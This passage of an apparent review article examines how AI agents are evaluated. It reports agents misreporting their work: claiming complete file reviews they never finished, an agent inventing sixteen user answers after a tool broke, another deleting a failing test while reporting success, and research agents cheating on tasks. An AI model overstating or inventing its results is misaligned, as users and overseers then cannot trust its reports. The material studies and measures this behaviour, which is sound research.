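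Ana's agent told her in its closing message that it had checked the policy. Users often read only this message, and so do some graders. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tests how well such messages match the trace. In its benchmark, OverclaimBench, an agent reviews a set of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service, and reports how much it covered. The files fit in every model's context window, so no model had to skip any for lack of room.

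The researchers counted a file as read if the agent's tool results contained even one line unique to that file. They also counted files read by subagents, which are helper agents whose activity the software stores separately. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
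| Claimed that the review was complete | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reports in the first two rows misleading, and together these rows add up to 80.4%. The share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Requiring agents to use subagents led to more complete reviews, but it did not make the reports on incomplete reviews more honest.

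Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had read something from every file. The false claim didn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8% when they hadn't. But a user who trusted the claim would have had no reason to review the files again.

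Agents that admitted a gap missed even more of the defects, 76.8%. A grader that counted only the defects found would therefore rank the honest reports last, although they are the ones that would lead a user to keep looking. Agents trained with such a grader would get no reward for admitting that they didn't finish.

The 80.4% figure doesn't apply to agents' work in general. It comes from only five scenarios, which Smyth and colleagues developed mainly by testing them on Claude Opus. They designed the scenarios to be demanding, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior.

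Studies of other tasks have found errors in the same direction. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents build or improve other agents and then report on their work. The traces contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion. They contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests that an agent's admission of failure is more trustworthy than its claim of success.

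*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 69.3% of the unfaithful claims it examined, 235 in all, overstated success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done. But it had uploaded them to the wrong place, so the pull request the user wanted to update hadn't changed. The test results didn't show this because the code itself worked.

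### How often this happens in real use

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) looked for similar behavior in about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce, the AI research organization where Zhang works. A language model checked the sessions for "overselling", where the agent described its work to the user more favorably than the trace supported. A second model tried to rebut each case the first had labeled severe.

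In one session, an agent reported converting a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't get to work. The labeling instructions for *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* include a worse example, in which an agent was supposed to interview a user about a project, but the question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent made up all 16 answers and saved them as the user's decisions, and the user then asked where they had come from.

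Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. A case counted as severe only if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as deploying untested code. This is one reason these rates are so much lower than OverclaimBench's, which includes every incomplete review the agent failed to disclose. Another is that Zhang's sessions include many short or easy jobs in which an agent has nothing to hide.

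The difference between 1.8% and 0.1% is hard to interpret because the two groups of users gave their agents different work. For the same reason, Zhang warns against using the data to compare models. Even at the lower rate, a company that ran 10,000 sessions a day would have about 10 severe cases daily.

### Would better benchmarks or more outcomes be enough?

Trace analysis is one of the ways developers find out what to repair in a benchmark. The faults in *τ-bench* survived its developers' checks, and the leaked test examples stayed in its official code until researchers analyzed the traces. More careful checking and design could reduce the need to read traces. Anyone who compared the airline's policy with the answer key could have found the contradictions before running an agent, and Kouremetis and colleagues recommend preventing cheating through the test environment instead of relying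 on instructions. But Kirgis and colleagues argue that no one can foresee every shortcut, especially as agents become more capable and tasks get longer.

Another objection is that a success should count however the agent reaches it, because getting the right result by an unexpected route is also a useful ability, and separate tests can look for dangerous behavior. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is supposed to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and that an agent whose success depends on a quirk of the test may fail after a small change.

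The refund to Ana shows what is at stake. With enough varied tasks, an outcome test would eventually include an Anna who hadn't yet had a refund, and the agent would fail. The question is how long that would take. Suppose the agent tries to refund the wrong customer in 4% of its runs, and the tool happens to block three quarters of those attempts. Only 1% of runs then end with a wrong refund. The probability that 100 test runs include no wrong refund is

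$$0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$$

but the probability that their traces include no attempt at one is

$$0.96^{100}\approx 2\%$$

An evaluator who checks only the database has more than a one in three chance of missing the problem, while one who also reads the traces will almost certainly find it. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading a small set of traces closely is worth more than additional runs, though they don't measure the difference. They are right in this example because near misses are more common than failures. If the tool never blocked a wrong refund, every attempt would show up in the database, and the traces would help explain the failures but wouldn't reveal more of them.

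## Can an agent's steps be scored without prescribing one route?

Ana's refund passed the database check, although the agent had first tried to refund Anna. Comparing the run with a recorded demonstration would reveal that attempt, but it would also penalize an agent that took correct steps in a different order. *EnvFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, gives the example of two lookups that can run in either order because neither depends on the other. Evaluators therefore want step scores that accept any correct route but penalize invalid or harmful steps.

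### Four designs, one run

The table shows how four designs would score Ana's run, in which the agent also never asked her to confirm the refund.

| Design | What the evaluator supplies | Result for this run | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference route | one correct sequence of calls | loses marks for the attempt on Anna's account | penalizes other correct routes |
| Checkpoints | results to reach, such as opening the right account and issuing the refund | full marks | ignores harm between checkpoints |
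| Required and forbidden events | rules, such as "ask before any refund" | fails, because the agent didn't ask | covers only what somebody wrote a rule for |
| Executability | a copy of the tools and database in which to replay the calls | first invalid call at step 2 | accepts wrong calls that work |

Most existing evaluators of agents' steps rely on a single reference route, according to *DynSTEER* (2026). *AgentLens* (2026) instead merges at least two passing runs of a coding task into a branching graph, treats equivalent actions as the same, and compares new runs with every branch. The graph still contains only routes that some agent has already taken. If one of the merged runs were like Ana's, the attempt on Anna's account would become part of an approved route. *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) gives the reference to an LLM judge and instructs it to treat the reference as one possible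 solution and accept valid alternatives. This is more flexible, but the score then depends on what the judge considers valid.

Rules about events in a run can score an agent's steps without prescribing one route. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) applied such rules to the airline and retail tasks in *τ-bench*. They counted a success only if the run also passed six checks, including whether the agent followed the policy, described it correctly, and reported only data that the tools had returned. Between 27% and 78% of the successes that the benchmark reported for GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking and Mistral Large 3 failed at least one check, and excluding them changed the ranking of the models.

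GPT-5 judged these checks, so some failures may be false alarms. If each check wrongly failed 5% of clean runs, independently of the others, 26% of clean runs would fail at least one of the six ($1-0.95^6$), which is close to the lowest figure but far below the highest.

### Could each call run?

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether each call could run when the agent made it, which requires neither a reference route nor a judge. The tool must exist, the arguments must fit its format, and any record the call refers to must exist and be current. The agent must also have obtained the information it needs and met the tool's stated preconditions, and the environment must accept the call. A program checks all this by replaying the calls in order. A prefix, meaning the first $k$ calls of a run, is executable if every call in it meets these conditions.

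Here is a short run, adapted from the paper's example of deleting a phone contact:

| Step | Call | Result | Valid call? | Executable prefix? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refund, with Ana's email address in place of the order number | the tool finds no such order and changes nothing | no | no |
| 2 | search for Ana's orders | the tool returns the order number | yes | no |
| 3 | refund, with that order number | the tool pays Ana \$40 | yes | no |

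Steps 2 and 3 are valid calls, but their prefixes still include the invalid first call. The first-error depth $F$ is the position of the first invalid call, or $T+1$ if a run of $T$ calls has none. Here $T=3$ and $F=1$. Rezaeian and colleagues also average $(F-1)/T$, the share of each run that comes before the first invalid call. For this run, that share is 0. If the agent had searched first, whether by name, email or phone number, it would have needed only two calls, both valid, and earned full credit.

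Two rates summarize a set of runs. The trajectory executability rate $q$ is the share of runs with no invalid call. The recovery rate $r$ is the share of the remaining runs that still succeed. If $s$ is the success rate among runs with no invalid call, then

$$P(\text{success}) = q\,s + (1-q)\,r$$

The first term covers runs that succeed without an invalid call, and the second covers runs that succeed after recovering from one. The identity always holds because every run either contains an invalid call or doesn't.

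### The same success rate with half the valid runs

Rezaeian and colleagues used 564 tasks: 200 from BFCL, a benchmark of multi-step tool calls, 200 from ToolSandbox, where calls change a simulated system, and all 164 airline and retail tasks in *τ³-Bench*. Three models attempted each task once with each of four agent designs, for 6,768 runs. The simplest design, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The second writes a plan but need not follow it, and the third works from its plan. The fourth also works from a plan, but a language model checks it first, and the agent can write up to five drafts.

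These are the results for GPT-5.4 on BFCL:

| Agent design | Runs with no invalid call | Recoveries after an invalid call | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 69% | 0 of 61 | 61% |
| Optional plan | 78% | 0 of 44 | 78% |
| Works from its plan | 47% | 93 of 106 | 94% |
| Works from a checked plan | 94% | 0 of 12 | 94% |

By final success, the two agents that worked from a plan were equally good. By executability, the one with the checked plan was twice as good. The identity shows how the agent with the unchecked plan reached 94%:

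$$0.47\times 1 + 0.53\times 0.88 \approx 0.94$$

About half of its successes were therefore recoveries. With Llama 4 Maverick, the same design succeeded in 148 of 200 runs, although only 10 of the 200 had no invalid calls.

GPT-5.4 recovered in 88% of the runs that went wrong under an unchecked plan, but in none of those that went wrong under the other designs. Following an unchecked plan probably produced many additional errors that were easy to repair, rather than making the model much better at repairing the same errors. A recovery rate therefore depends on which errors an agent makes as well as on how well it handles them, and it means little without the number of runs it is based on.

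On BFCL, checking the plan reduced invalid calls but did not raise final success. On ToolSandbox, it raised GPT-5.4's executability rate from 48% to 94%. Final success fell from 69% to 63%, though that difference could be chance.

Few failures on the airline and retail tasks involved invalid calls. Across the four designs, 93% to 95% of GPT-5.4's runs had no invalid call, but only 43% to 51% succeeded. With ReAct, 155 of the 164 runs had no invalid call, and about 44% of those succeeded. The plan check brought no clear gain on these tasks. In a separate comparison, it changed the executability rate by 0.6 points, well within chance, and added about 41,000 tokens and three minutes per task.

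Ana's run shows how an agent can fail with valid calls. If Anna had not already received a refund, the tool would have accepted the call on Anna's account and paid \$40 to the wrong customer. That run would have scored higher on executability than the actual run, in which the tool blocked the payment.

### When a repaired call matters

An invalid call that the agent later repairs may be anything from a harmless typo to a near miss. Cao and colleagues separate an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and communicating with the user, which helps distinguish these cases. A failed lookup changes nothing and usually wastes only a little time, but it matters if each call is expensive, if the service locks an account after several failed attempts, or if the agent was looking up someone else's private data.

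A failed attempt to change data deserves more attention than a failed lookup. The tool would reject an order number in the wrong format every time, but if the agent chose the wrong customer, as with Anna, the next attempt might go through. An error message also doesn't prove that nothing happened. A refund call may time out after the bank has processed the payment, and an agent that simply tries again would pay Ana twice. For the shop, separate counts of failed lookups and failed refunds would be more useful than one executability rate.

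It also matters whether the agent caused the failure. An agent can't prevent an outage, so it is more useful to measure how it responds. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) made tool calls fail or stall at random in a benchmark of office and service tasks, raising the failure rate from 0% to 60% for three models. Pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) hardly changed, but pass^3 (success in all three) fell by as much as 24 percentage points, so the agents could usually work around the failures, but not reliably.

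### Three sources of evidence

*Claw-Eval* grades its 300 tasks on 2,159 separate criteria, using three records of each run: the trace, the simulated services' audit logs of the requests they received, and a snapshot of the files and other results that exist after the run. If a refund call timed out, for example, the trace would show an error, the payment service's log would show whether one or two requests arrived, and the snapshot would show what the agent left behind.

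The score combines completion of the task, recovery from deliberately caused errors, and safety:

$$\text{score}=\text{safety}\times(0.8\times\text{completion}+0.2\times\text{recovery})$$

The safety score multiplies the rest of the score, so an agent can't make up for a serious violation by doing more of the task. But recovery counts as 1 if no errors occurred, and Ye and colleagues introduced none in their main comparison, so every agent automatically received the 0.2 points for recovery. With the pass mark at 0.75, a safe run could pass with 69% of the completion marks.

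Ye and colleagues also tested whether a single LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could replace their combination of fixed rules and judged criteria. In more than 2,000 runs, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined method found (44%) and 15 of the 118 robustness failures (13%). Two people then reviewed each disputed case without knowing which method had flagged it. They agreed with the combined method on all 12 safety cases and 13 of the 15 robustness cases.

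Ye and colleagues present this as the result of grading without the trace, which is misleading because the judge had the whole conversation, every tool call and the grading code. It lacked only the audit logs and snapshots. Some of its misses may have come from those missing records, but Ye and colleagues also found that it applied rules unreliably and sometimes explained away what the agent had done. The result supports using code for any rule that code can check, but it doesn't show how much a grader would miss without a trace. With only 27 violations, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 63%.

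### Scoring a skill only where the agent needed it

Checkpoints can also show whether a run tested the skill in question. If the shop wants to know whether its agent asks for confirmation before issuing a refund, a run in which the agent never found the order provides no evidence.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, applied this idea to agents that attack simulated computer systems. In their main task, an agent has to discover a value, complete 2, 8 or 20 intermediate actions, and then use the value again. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs, which looks like poor memory. But it found the value in only six runs, and five of those succeeded:

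$$\frac{5}{15}=\frac{6}{15}\times\frac{5}{6}$$

Nine of the agent's ten failures happened before it found the value it needed to remember. In a larger study of the version with eight intermediate actions, 205 of the 210 runs that found the value succeeded.

From the traces, the model appeared to be using the wrong protocol to contact the services. Shao and colleagues tested this by telling the agent in some runs which services were websites and which required a remote login, and in others sending it an irrelevant message of the same length. The agent found the value in 95.4% of runs with the hint and 65.5% without it.

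When the experiment was repeated unchanged with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model found the value in 98.9% of the runs with the irrelevant message but only 79.1% with the hint. Of the 249 runs that found the value, with or without the hint, 90 succeeded (36%). The newer model usually found the value but often failed afterward, for reasons the study did not identify, so a diagnosis made with one model may be wrong for its successor.

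Scores for exposed runs, those that reached the relevant point, can mislead if an agent reaches that point only on easy tasks. Suppose one agent reaches the refund step for 20 of 100 customers and handles 18 correctly, while another reaches it for 90 and handles 72 correctly. The first agent scores 90% on exposed runs and the second 80%, but the second helps four times as many customers. Shao and colleagues therefore report overall success alongside the results for exposed runs.

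### Following the procedure

In some jobs the procedure is part of the task. A shop that promises to ask for confirmation before every refund breaks its promise if the agent doesn't ask, even if the customer would have agreed. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026) argue in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* that evaluations for critical uses should include a compliance score. Experts write yes-or-no questions about how the agent should work, and a language model answers them from the full trace. The score is the share of "yes" answers, and the experts can choose to give important steps more weight.

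This approach was tried on 20 research tasks with 133 questions in total. One task is to find how many points the Formula 1 drivers aged over 28 scored in a particular race.

| Agent's model | Weighted compliance score | Correct answer? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 97 | no |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | yes |
| o3-mini | 25 | no |

GPT-4.1 lost 16 points for adding up the drivers' points itself instead of running code. GPT-4.1-mini lost at most 3 points for misidentifying the drivers, even though that error made its answer wrong. Gritta and colleagues deliberately weighted tool use more heavily than reasoning, and they leave the choice of weights to experts in each field. Still, requiring code to add five small numbers prescribes a route, and here the requirement penalized the only agent that got the answer right.

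The o3-mini score is more informative. That agent skipped the race calendar, picked the wrong race and pretended to run code, so its low score reflects behavior that would be dangerous in other settings. Gritta and colleagues recommend inspecting runs in which compliance is high and accuracy low, or the reverse, because the cause may be a shortcut, a faulty question or a valid route that nobody had considered. Using the score this way seems better than using it to rank agents.

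### When step scores become another proxy

Step scores are good for locating the cause of a known failure but much less reliable as a substitute for the outcome, partly because an agent can avoid errors by doing less. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or wrong. Neutral steps include reasonable exploration, such as following a valid link to a page that turns out to be unavailable. Even in failed BFCL runs, 64.3% of the steps were helpful. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it gave up early on hard tasks and had fewer chances to go wrong.

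The score also depends on how evaluators treat the steps that follow from an error. Suppose the agent finds Ana, opens the wrong order, reads its details, asks her to confirm, and issues the refund. Fan and colleagues count every step that depends on an error as wrong until the agent corrects it, so only one of these five steps would count as correct. Under Gritta and colleagues' checklists, later steps can earn marks independently, so the same run could score four out of five. The wrong order is refunded in both cases, and a developer fixing the problem mainly needs to know that the agent went wrong at the second step.

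Agents with very different success rates can have nearly equal step scores. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on series of questions that require figures and tables from several research papers. One score measures how much of the required evidence an agent opened for the questions it answered correctly. GPT-5.2 scored 86.1% and human experts 86.9%, but GPT-5.2 answered every question correctly in only 39.6% of the series, compared with 85.1% for the experts. The evidence score excludes the questions GPT-5.2 got wrong, so it doesn't reflect this gap. The experts also answered correctly without opening about 13% of the evidence listed as required, so the listed route was probably not the only one.

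The risk is greater when a step score is used as a training target. *EnvFactory* rewards an agent partly for matching a reference sequence of calls and partly for leaving the database in the right state, and penalizes unnecessarily long runs. If the two parts had equal weight, an agent that issued the right refund but matched only half of the reference would earn 0.75 before any penalty, while one that copied the reference would earn 1. The partial credit may help an agent that rarely reaches the right state. Once the agent usually reaches it, a developer can reduce the weight on matching so training no longer penalizes other correct routes.

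## What can replaying a recorded run establish?

Rezaeian and colleagues replayed agents' calls to find out which of them could run. Replay has other uses too, and a recording that is good enough for one may be useless for another. The shop could use its record of Ana's kettle refund in four ways:

- run the same calls again on a fresh copy of the database, to check that they still end in one \$40 refund
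- give a new agent the recorded tool results, so that nobody has to keep a working shop for it to act in
- restart the run just before the agent tried to refund Anna, change one thing, and see whether the agent still makes the mistake
- turn Ana's request and the shop's data into a test for future agents

### A log has no results for actions that nobody took

If the agent searched for Ana by name, the log contains what that search returned. It doesn't contain what a search by order number would have returned. For single decisions, there is a way around this. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, wanted to know how often visitors to Yahoo's front page would click if a new program chose the articles. Their method goes through a log of visits and keeps only those where the new program picks the article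 that the visitor actually saw:

$$\text{estimated click rate}=\frac{\text{clicks in the visits kept}}{\text{visits kept}}$$

If the website chose among $K$ articles at random, each visit has a $1/K$ chance of being kept, so an evaluator who wants $T$ usable visits needs about $KT$ logged visits. With 20 articles, 100,000 logged visits yield about 5,000 usable ones.

If the website had shown a football story mainly to football fans instead of choosing stories at random, replaying a program that shows it to everyone would keep mostly fans' visits, and the estimate would be too high. Li and colleagues can correct for other randomized ways of choosing, but they then need more data. They also assume that visits are independent, so that dropping one doesn't affect the next.

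The steps of an agent's run are not independent. If a new agent would have acted differently at step three, the log's fourth step follows from an action that the new agent didn't take, so the evaluator has to discard the whole run. Suppose the logged agent chose at random among five equally likely actions at each of six steps. The probability that a logged run matches a given sequence is

$$\left(\frac{1}{5}\right)^6=\frac{1}{15{,}625}$$

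With 1,000 logged runs, there is a 94% chance that none of them matches.

A more general method weights each logged run by the probability that the new agent would take the run's actions, divided by the probability that the old agent would. This doesn't help here, because the rare matching run gets a weight of 15,625 and every other run gets zero. Real agents also don't choose at random, and if the old agent always searched by name, no amount of logging will show what happens after a search by order number. Two similar agents would match more often, but if both are deterministic, the matching runs are exactly those where the difference between the agents had no effect.

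Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a log stops applying once a different model takes over. She took coding agents' runs on SWE-bench Verified, rebuilt the situation partway through by rerunning the recorded commands, and let a different model continue. In a control group, the original model continued. The rebuilding worked almost perfectly, with the commands' exit codes matching the record in 707 of 708 cases. But when a larger model took over at the 30% point, only 3% of the remaining logged steps still described its situation. When a smaller model took over from the larger one, 8% did.

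The change of model does not explain all of this. When the small model continued its own runs, only 27% of the remaining steps stayed valid, even though its settings were supposed to make it deterministic. The figure for the larger model, which ran on differently compressed weights, was 74%.

Gonuguntla also tried to predict whether a switch would succeed from the second model's own logged run on the same task. A success occurred or was predicted in only five cases, and the prediction was wrong in all five. Always predicting failure would have been right in two of them. There were so few cases because these small models solved at most 3% of the tasks.

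### Serving recorded results to a new agent

In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) accept this limit to give every model the same test. Agents in their benchmark use 121 servers that offer tools such as databases and financial data. An agent first completes each task on the live servers. The researchers record its calls and the results, then extract the effects that a solution must produce. A model under test can make its calls in a different order and add unnecessary ones. It receives the recorded result if its call is close enough to a recorded one, and an error otherwise.

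A new agent can therefore fail because it took a route that the reference agent never tried. If the reference agent found Ana by name, a search by order number returns an error, although it would have worked in the real shop. Such a route also counts as wrong under step accuracy, but in a replay the agent sees the error and can try something else.

People reviewed the results of the strongest model that the researchers ran on their own hardware. Across 975 reviews, they would have passed 230 of the 461 runs that the grader failed and rejected 26 of the 514 that it passed. The model succeeded 74% of the time by their judgment and 53% by the grader's. The grader may have failed some of the 230 because the model took a route that wasn't tried in the recorded run, or used an equivalent tool that was missing from the list of acceptable ones. Kamiński and colleagues treat their scores as lower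 bounds. A low score is weak evidence that an agent can't do the work, and because the reviewers checked only one model, it isn't known whether models with unusual habits lose more points than others.

The alternative is to run every model on the live servers, but then a model tested in October would face a different test from one tested in July. When the researchers repeated 246 of the reference runs live, only 33% of the calls that completed returned the same result as before. The results differed because the servers had new data; hardly any of the calls had broken. Results from software development tools matched 90% of the time, while those from scholarly and government search services matched 19% to 25% of the time.

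### Running the same actions again

Repeating a run exactly should be easier, since the log has a result for every action. Liu and Lu (2026) tried this in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* with 71 failed GPT-4o runs in AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. Without calling a model, they executed each run's recorded code twice under each of two settings, for a total of 284 attempts. One setting used the random seed and time limit reconstructed from the original configuration. The other also reset the random-number generator before each of the agent's interactions with the apps.

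| What had to match the original run | Runs that matched, original settings | Runs that matched, generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and grade | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and grade | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Grade only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

By the strictest standard, whether 26 of the runs counted as reproducible depended on the setting. But of the 29 runs that didn't match under the original settings, 25 first differed only in the text about when a login token expires, which depends on a random number. When Liu and Lu let those 25 continue, 24 ended with the same database changes and grade, and one ran out of time. The other four runs differed in the database itself, although their grades were the same.

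Evaluators can ignore the expiry text when they check a published pass rate, but not when they have a live agent continue from the middle of the run, because the agent reads that text and may react to it.

Two replays can also agree on everything an evaluator checks and still behave differently afterwards. In one run, the two settings produced the same output, database and grade. Liu and Lu then sent both copies the same password reset request. Both gave the same response but stored different reset codes, because their random-number generators were in different states.

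The same run contained 20 logins. Resetting the generator each time made every login produce the same token, so logging out canceled the token the agent had received at the start. Without the resets, each login produced a different token, and the original one still worked after the logout. A later request to add a playlist succeeded in one copy and failed in the other. The resets made the replays match the printed record better, but they also changed which tokens were valid. Liu and Lu couldn't recover the original generator's full history, so they don't present the resets as the correct way to restore a run.

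The test code also caused false alarms. AppWorld's grader can redirect the export function from the agent's database to another one. An evaluator who exported the data after grading would have rejected ten of the 68 matching replays, even though the agent's data hadn't changed. Exporting from the original database fixed all ten.

These numbers come from one old version of AppWorld. When Liu and Lu checked 12 runs from BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark, everything they compared matched.

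### Restarting to find a cause

Suppose an agent refunds the wrong customer after a search returns both Ana and Anna. Someone who reads the trace might blame the ambiguous search result. To test this, the evaluator restores the shop to its state just before the agent read the result, removes Anna from the search result, and lets the agent continue ten times. The evaluator also runs ten continuations with the result unchanged, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. If the agent refunds the right customer nine times with the change and twice without it, the ambiguous result was probably a major cause. If it succeeds nine times either way, the original failure was mostly due to chance.

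Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) that any claim about what in an agent's history caused its behavior should be supported by experiments of this kind or come from a method they have validated. Many published explanations come from a person or a model reading finished transcripts, who can see that a mistake came before a failure but not what would have happened without it.

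The evaluator must choose whether to change only what the agent sees or the state of the system as well. If the agent has already sent Anna \$40, deleting that call from its history leaves a database that still records the refund and contradicts the history. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the evaluator should restart the run from a point before the refund. The state alone can greatly affect results. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct copy of the code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier work.

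A restart is informative only if it restores the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a scripted agent whose tools failed at random. They saved 24 states and restored each one five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved states were identical down to the byte, but they left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. After the researchers saved and restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

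Comparing restored copies only with one another would have missed the error. Comparing final grades would also have missed it, because they were the same in every case. An evaluator should compare at least one unchanged restored copy with the original run.

Explaining a failure by restarting the run can also take many runs. Trying three changes at each of 50 suspect events, with ten repeats of each change, takes 1,500 runs for one failure. Cha, Weon and Kang (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces*, trained a small model to predict which events are worth replaying. On types of trace it hadn't seen in training, its top five picks included 93% of the events that replay would have ranked highest. Five random picks included 45%, which suggests that a typical trace had only about a dozen events, so the method may not work as well on runs with hundreds of calls.

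Repeated restarts can agree on the best option even when that option rarely succeeds. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) restarted agents from 12 failed tasks and compared three ways to recover: trying again, checking the current result, and handing over to another agent. With one attempt at each, separate trials of GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on the best option or options 85.4% of the time, but the chosen options succeeded only 1.4% of the time. The trials agreed because all three options had failed and so tied for best. Options that succeed 90% and 80% of the time produce the same pattern of winners as options that succeed 20% and 10% of the time, so evaluators need to report the success rate as well as the winner.

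### Turning real use into tests

Developers can use a recorded incident to test whether a repair works. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes an agent that based a refund on the order number instead of the price. For order 1001, it could refund \$1,001 for a \$40 kettle. The developer adds a limit to the refund tool. The test then takes the model's faulty request from the record, actually runs the new tool on it in a safe copy of the system, and checks that the tool refuses.

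The test has to run the tool, because if the tool's result also comes from the record, the test shows a \$1,001 refund whatever the new code does. Chawla and Koul made 192 small changes to the repaired tools from six incidents. Their tests, which ran the tools, detected 51 of the changes, while tests that took every result from the record detected none. Most of the undetected changes had no effect on the recorded request, and none let the original unsafe action through.

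Such a test covers only the recorded mistake. A \$500 limit would stop the \$1,001 refund but still allow a \$400 refund for the same kettle. Chawla and Koul also used simulated models and wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together, so their study shows that the method works in principle but not how many real faults it would catch.

*Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) goes further and rebuilds the user's whole working environment, so that a new agent can approach the task in any way. Its 129 tasks come from about 20,000 sessions between users and coding agents in June and July 2026, and were chosen to resemble the overall mix of coding requests. Bug fixes make up only 14% of the real coding requests that had a task label, compared with 67% of the tasks in three versions of SWE-bench.

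A trace doesn't include a copy of the user's computer, so AI agents reconstruct it from clues. If the original agent read a file before editing it, they restore the earlier text. They leave out files that the original agent created, download public data, and write plausible content for files that the trace shows only in part. If the original agent used a software package before installing anything, the package must have been there from the start, but the rebuilt system should start without any package that the agent installed during the run.

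To check the result, Shi, Jie and colleagues run the original tool calls again. A language model compares each new result with the recorded one and gives it a score $m_t$ from 0 to 1. The replay score is the average over the $n$ calls it compares:

$$\text{replay score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} m_t$$

The recovery agents use low scores to find where repairs are needed, usually in three rounds or fewer, and a person then checks the result. In a trial with 143 sessions, 132 produced a system that the researchers could score. Those systems averaged 0.92, and 119 of them scored at least 0.8. In a separate trial, reviewers accepted 38 of 46 rebuilt sets of files.

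The average replay score can hide a serious gap. If 19 of 20 calls match perfectly and the other can't open the customer database, the score is 0.95, but a new agent may not be able to do the task. Replay also tests only the parts of the environment that the original agent used. A new agent may open a file that the original agent never opened, and that file may be missing or invented. Shi, Jie and colleagues report that some tasks lacked essential files even after a person had checked them.

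They then had models attempt the 129 tasks and graded their work with a language model. First attempts scored between 77% and 92% of the maximum. After the models received feedback, their scores rose by 10 points on average. The feedback was based on the same criteria as the grades, so part of this gain may only reflect models following the grader's instructions. A second attempt without feedback also helped, though less. In a trial with 56 pieces of work, the automated grades agreed only weakly with human grades, at 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The evidence for the rebuilt tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence for the models' scores.

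The selection also excluded requests that depended on private files, logins or remote systems that the researchers couldn't reproduce. That would rule out most of the shop agent's work, unless the shop built the tests from its own data.

### What to record

| Use of replay | What the record needs |
|---|---|
| Estimating results for a new way of choosing | every option available, the one chosen, the probability of choosing it, and the outcome |
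| Running the same actions again | the calls in order, software versions, the starting data, the clock, login tokens, the position in the random-number sequence, and a copy of the final data from before grading |
| Serving recorded results to a new agent | each call's exact inputs and result, the rule for matching new calls to old ones, and every call that found no match |
| Restarting with one change | the complete state at the restart point, what the agent had read, the model and its settings, an unchanged continuation for comparison, and the restart point that each outcome belongs to |
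| Turning real use into tests | the user's request, the files and software from before the agent began, which contents somebody had to guess, and what counts as a good result |

When evaluators sort results by action, they can easily lose track of which outcome came from which restart point. Xu and colleagues shuffled these pairings while keeping every outcome, and 8% to 13% of their conclusions changed.

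Real logs also contain personal data, which Chawla and Koul remove before storing anything. If the shop replaced Ana's and Anna's email addresses with the same placeholder, a replayed search would no longer distinguish between the two customers. The shop should instead give each customer her own invented address and use it throughout the record, which would protect their privacy and preserve the distinction the test depends on.

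## How far can traces and automated judges be trusted?

The traces that make replay possible are often too long for people to read. In HackBench, a collection of runs in which research agents cheated, the traces have a median length of over a million characters and 264 commands. Usually only one of those commands is the cheat, according to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026). Evaluators therefore leave most of the reading to an LLM judge. The judge's labels then become another proxy metric for what a careful person would conclude from the same trace, and they can have their own validity gap.

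### From a trace to a label

METR (2025) tested a simple judge on MALT, its collection of 10,919 agent transcripts. A program cuts each transcript into chunks and repeats the first five messages in every chunk, so each chunk shows what the task was. The judge returns a score from 0 to 10 and a reason. The evaluator chooses a cutoff and flags every run that scores above it.

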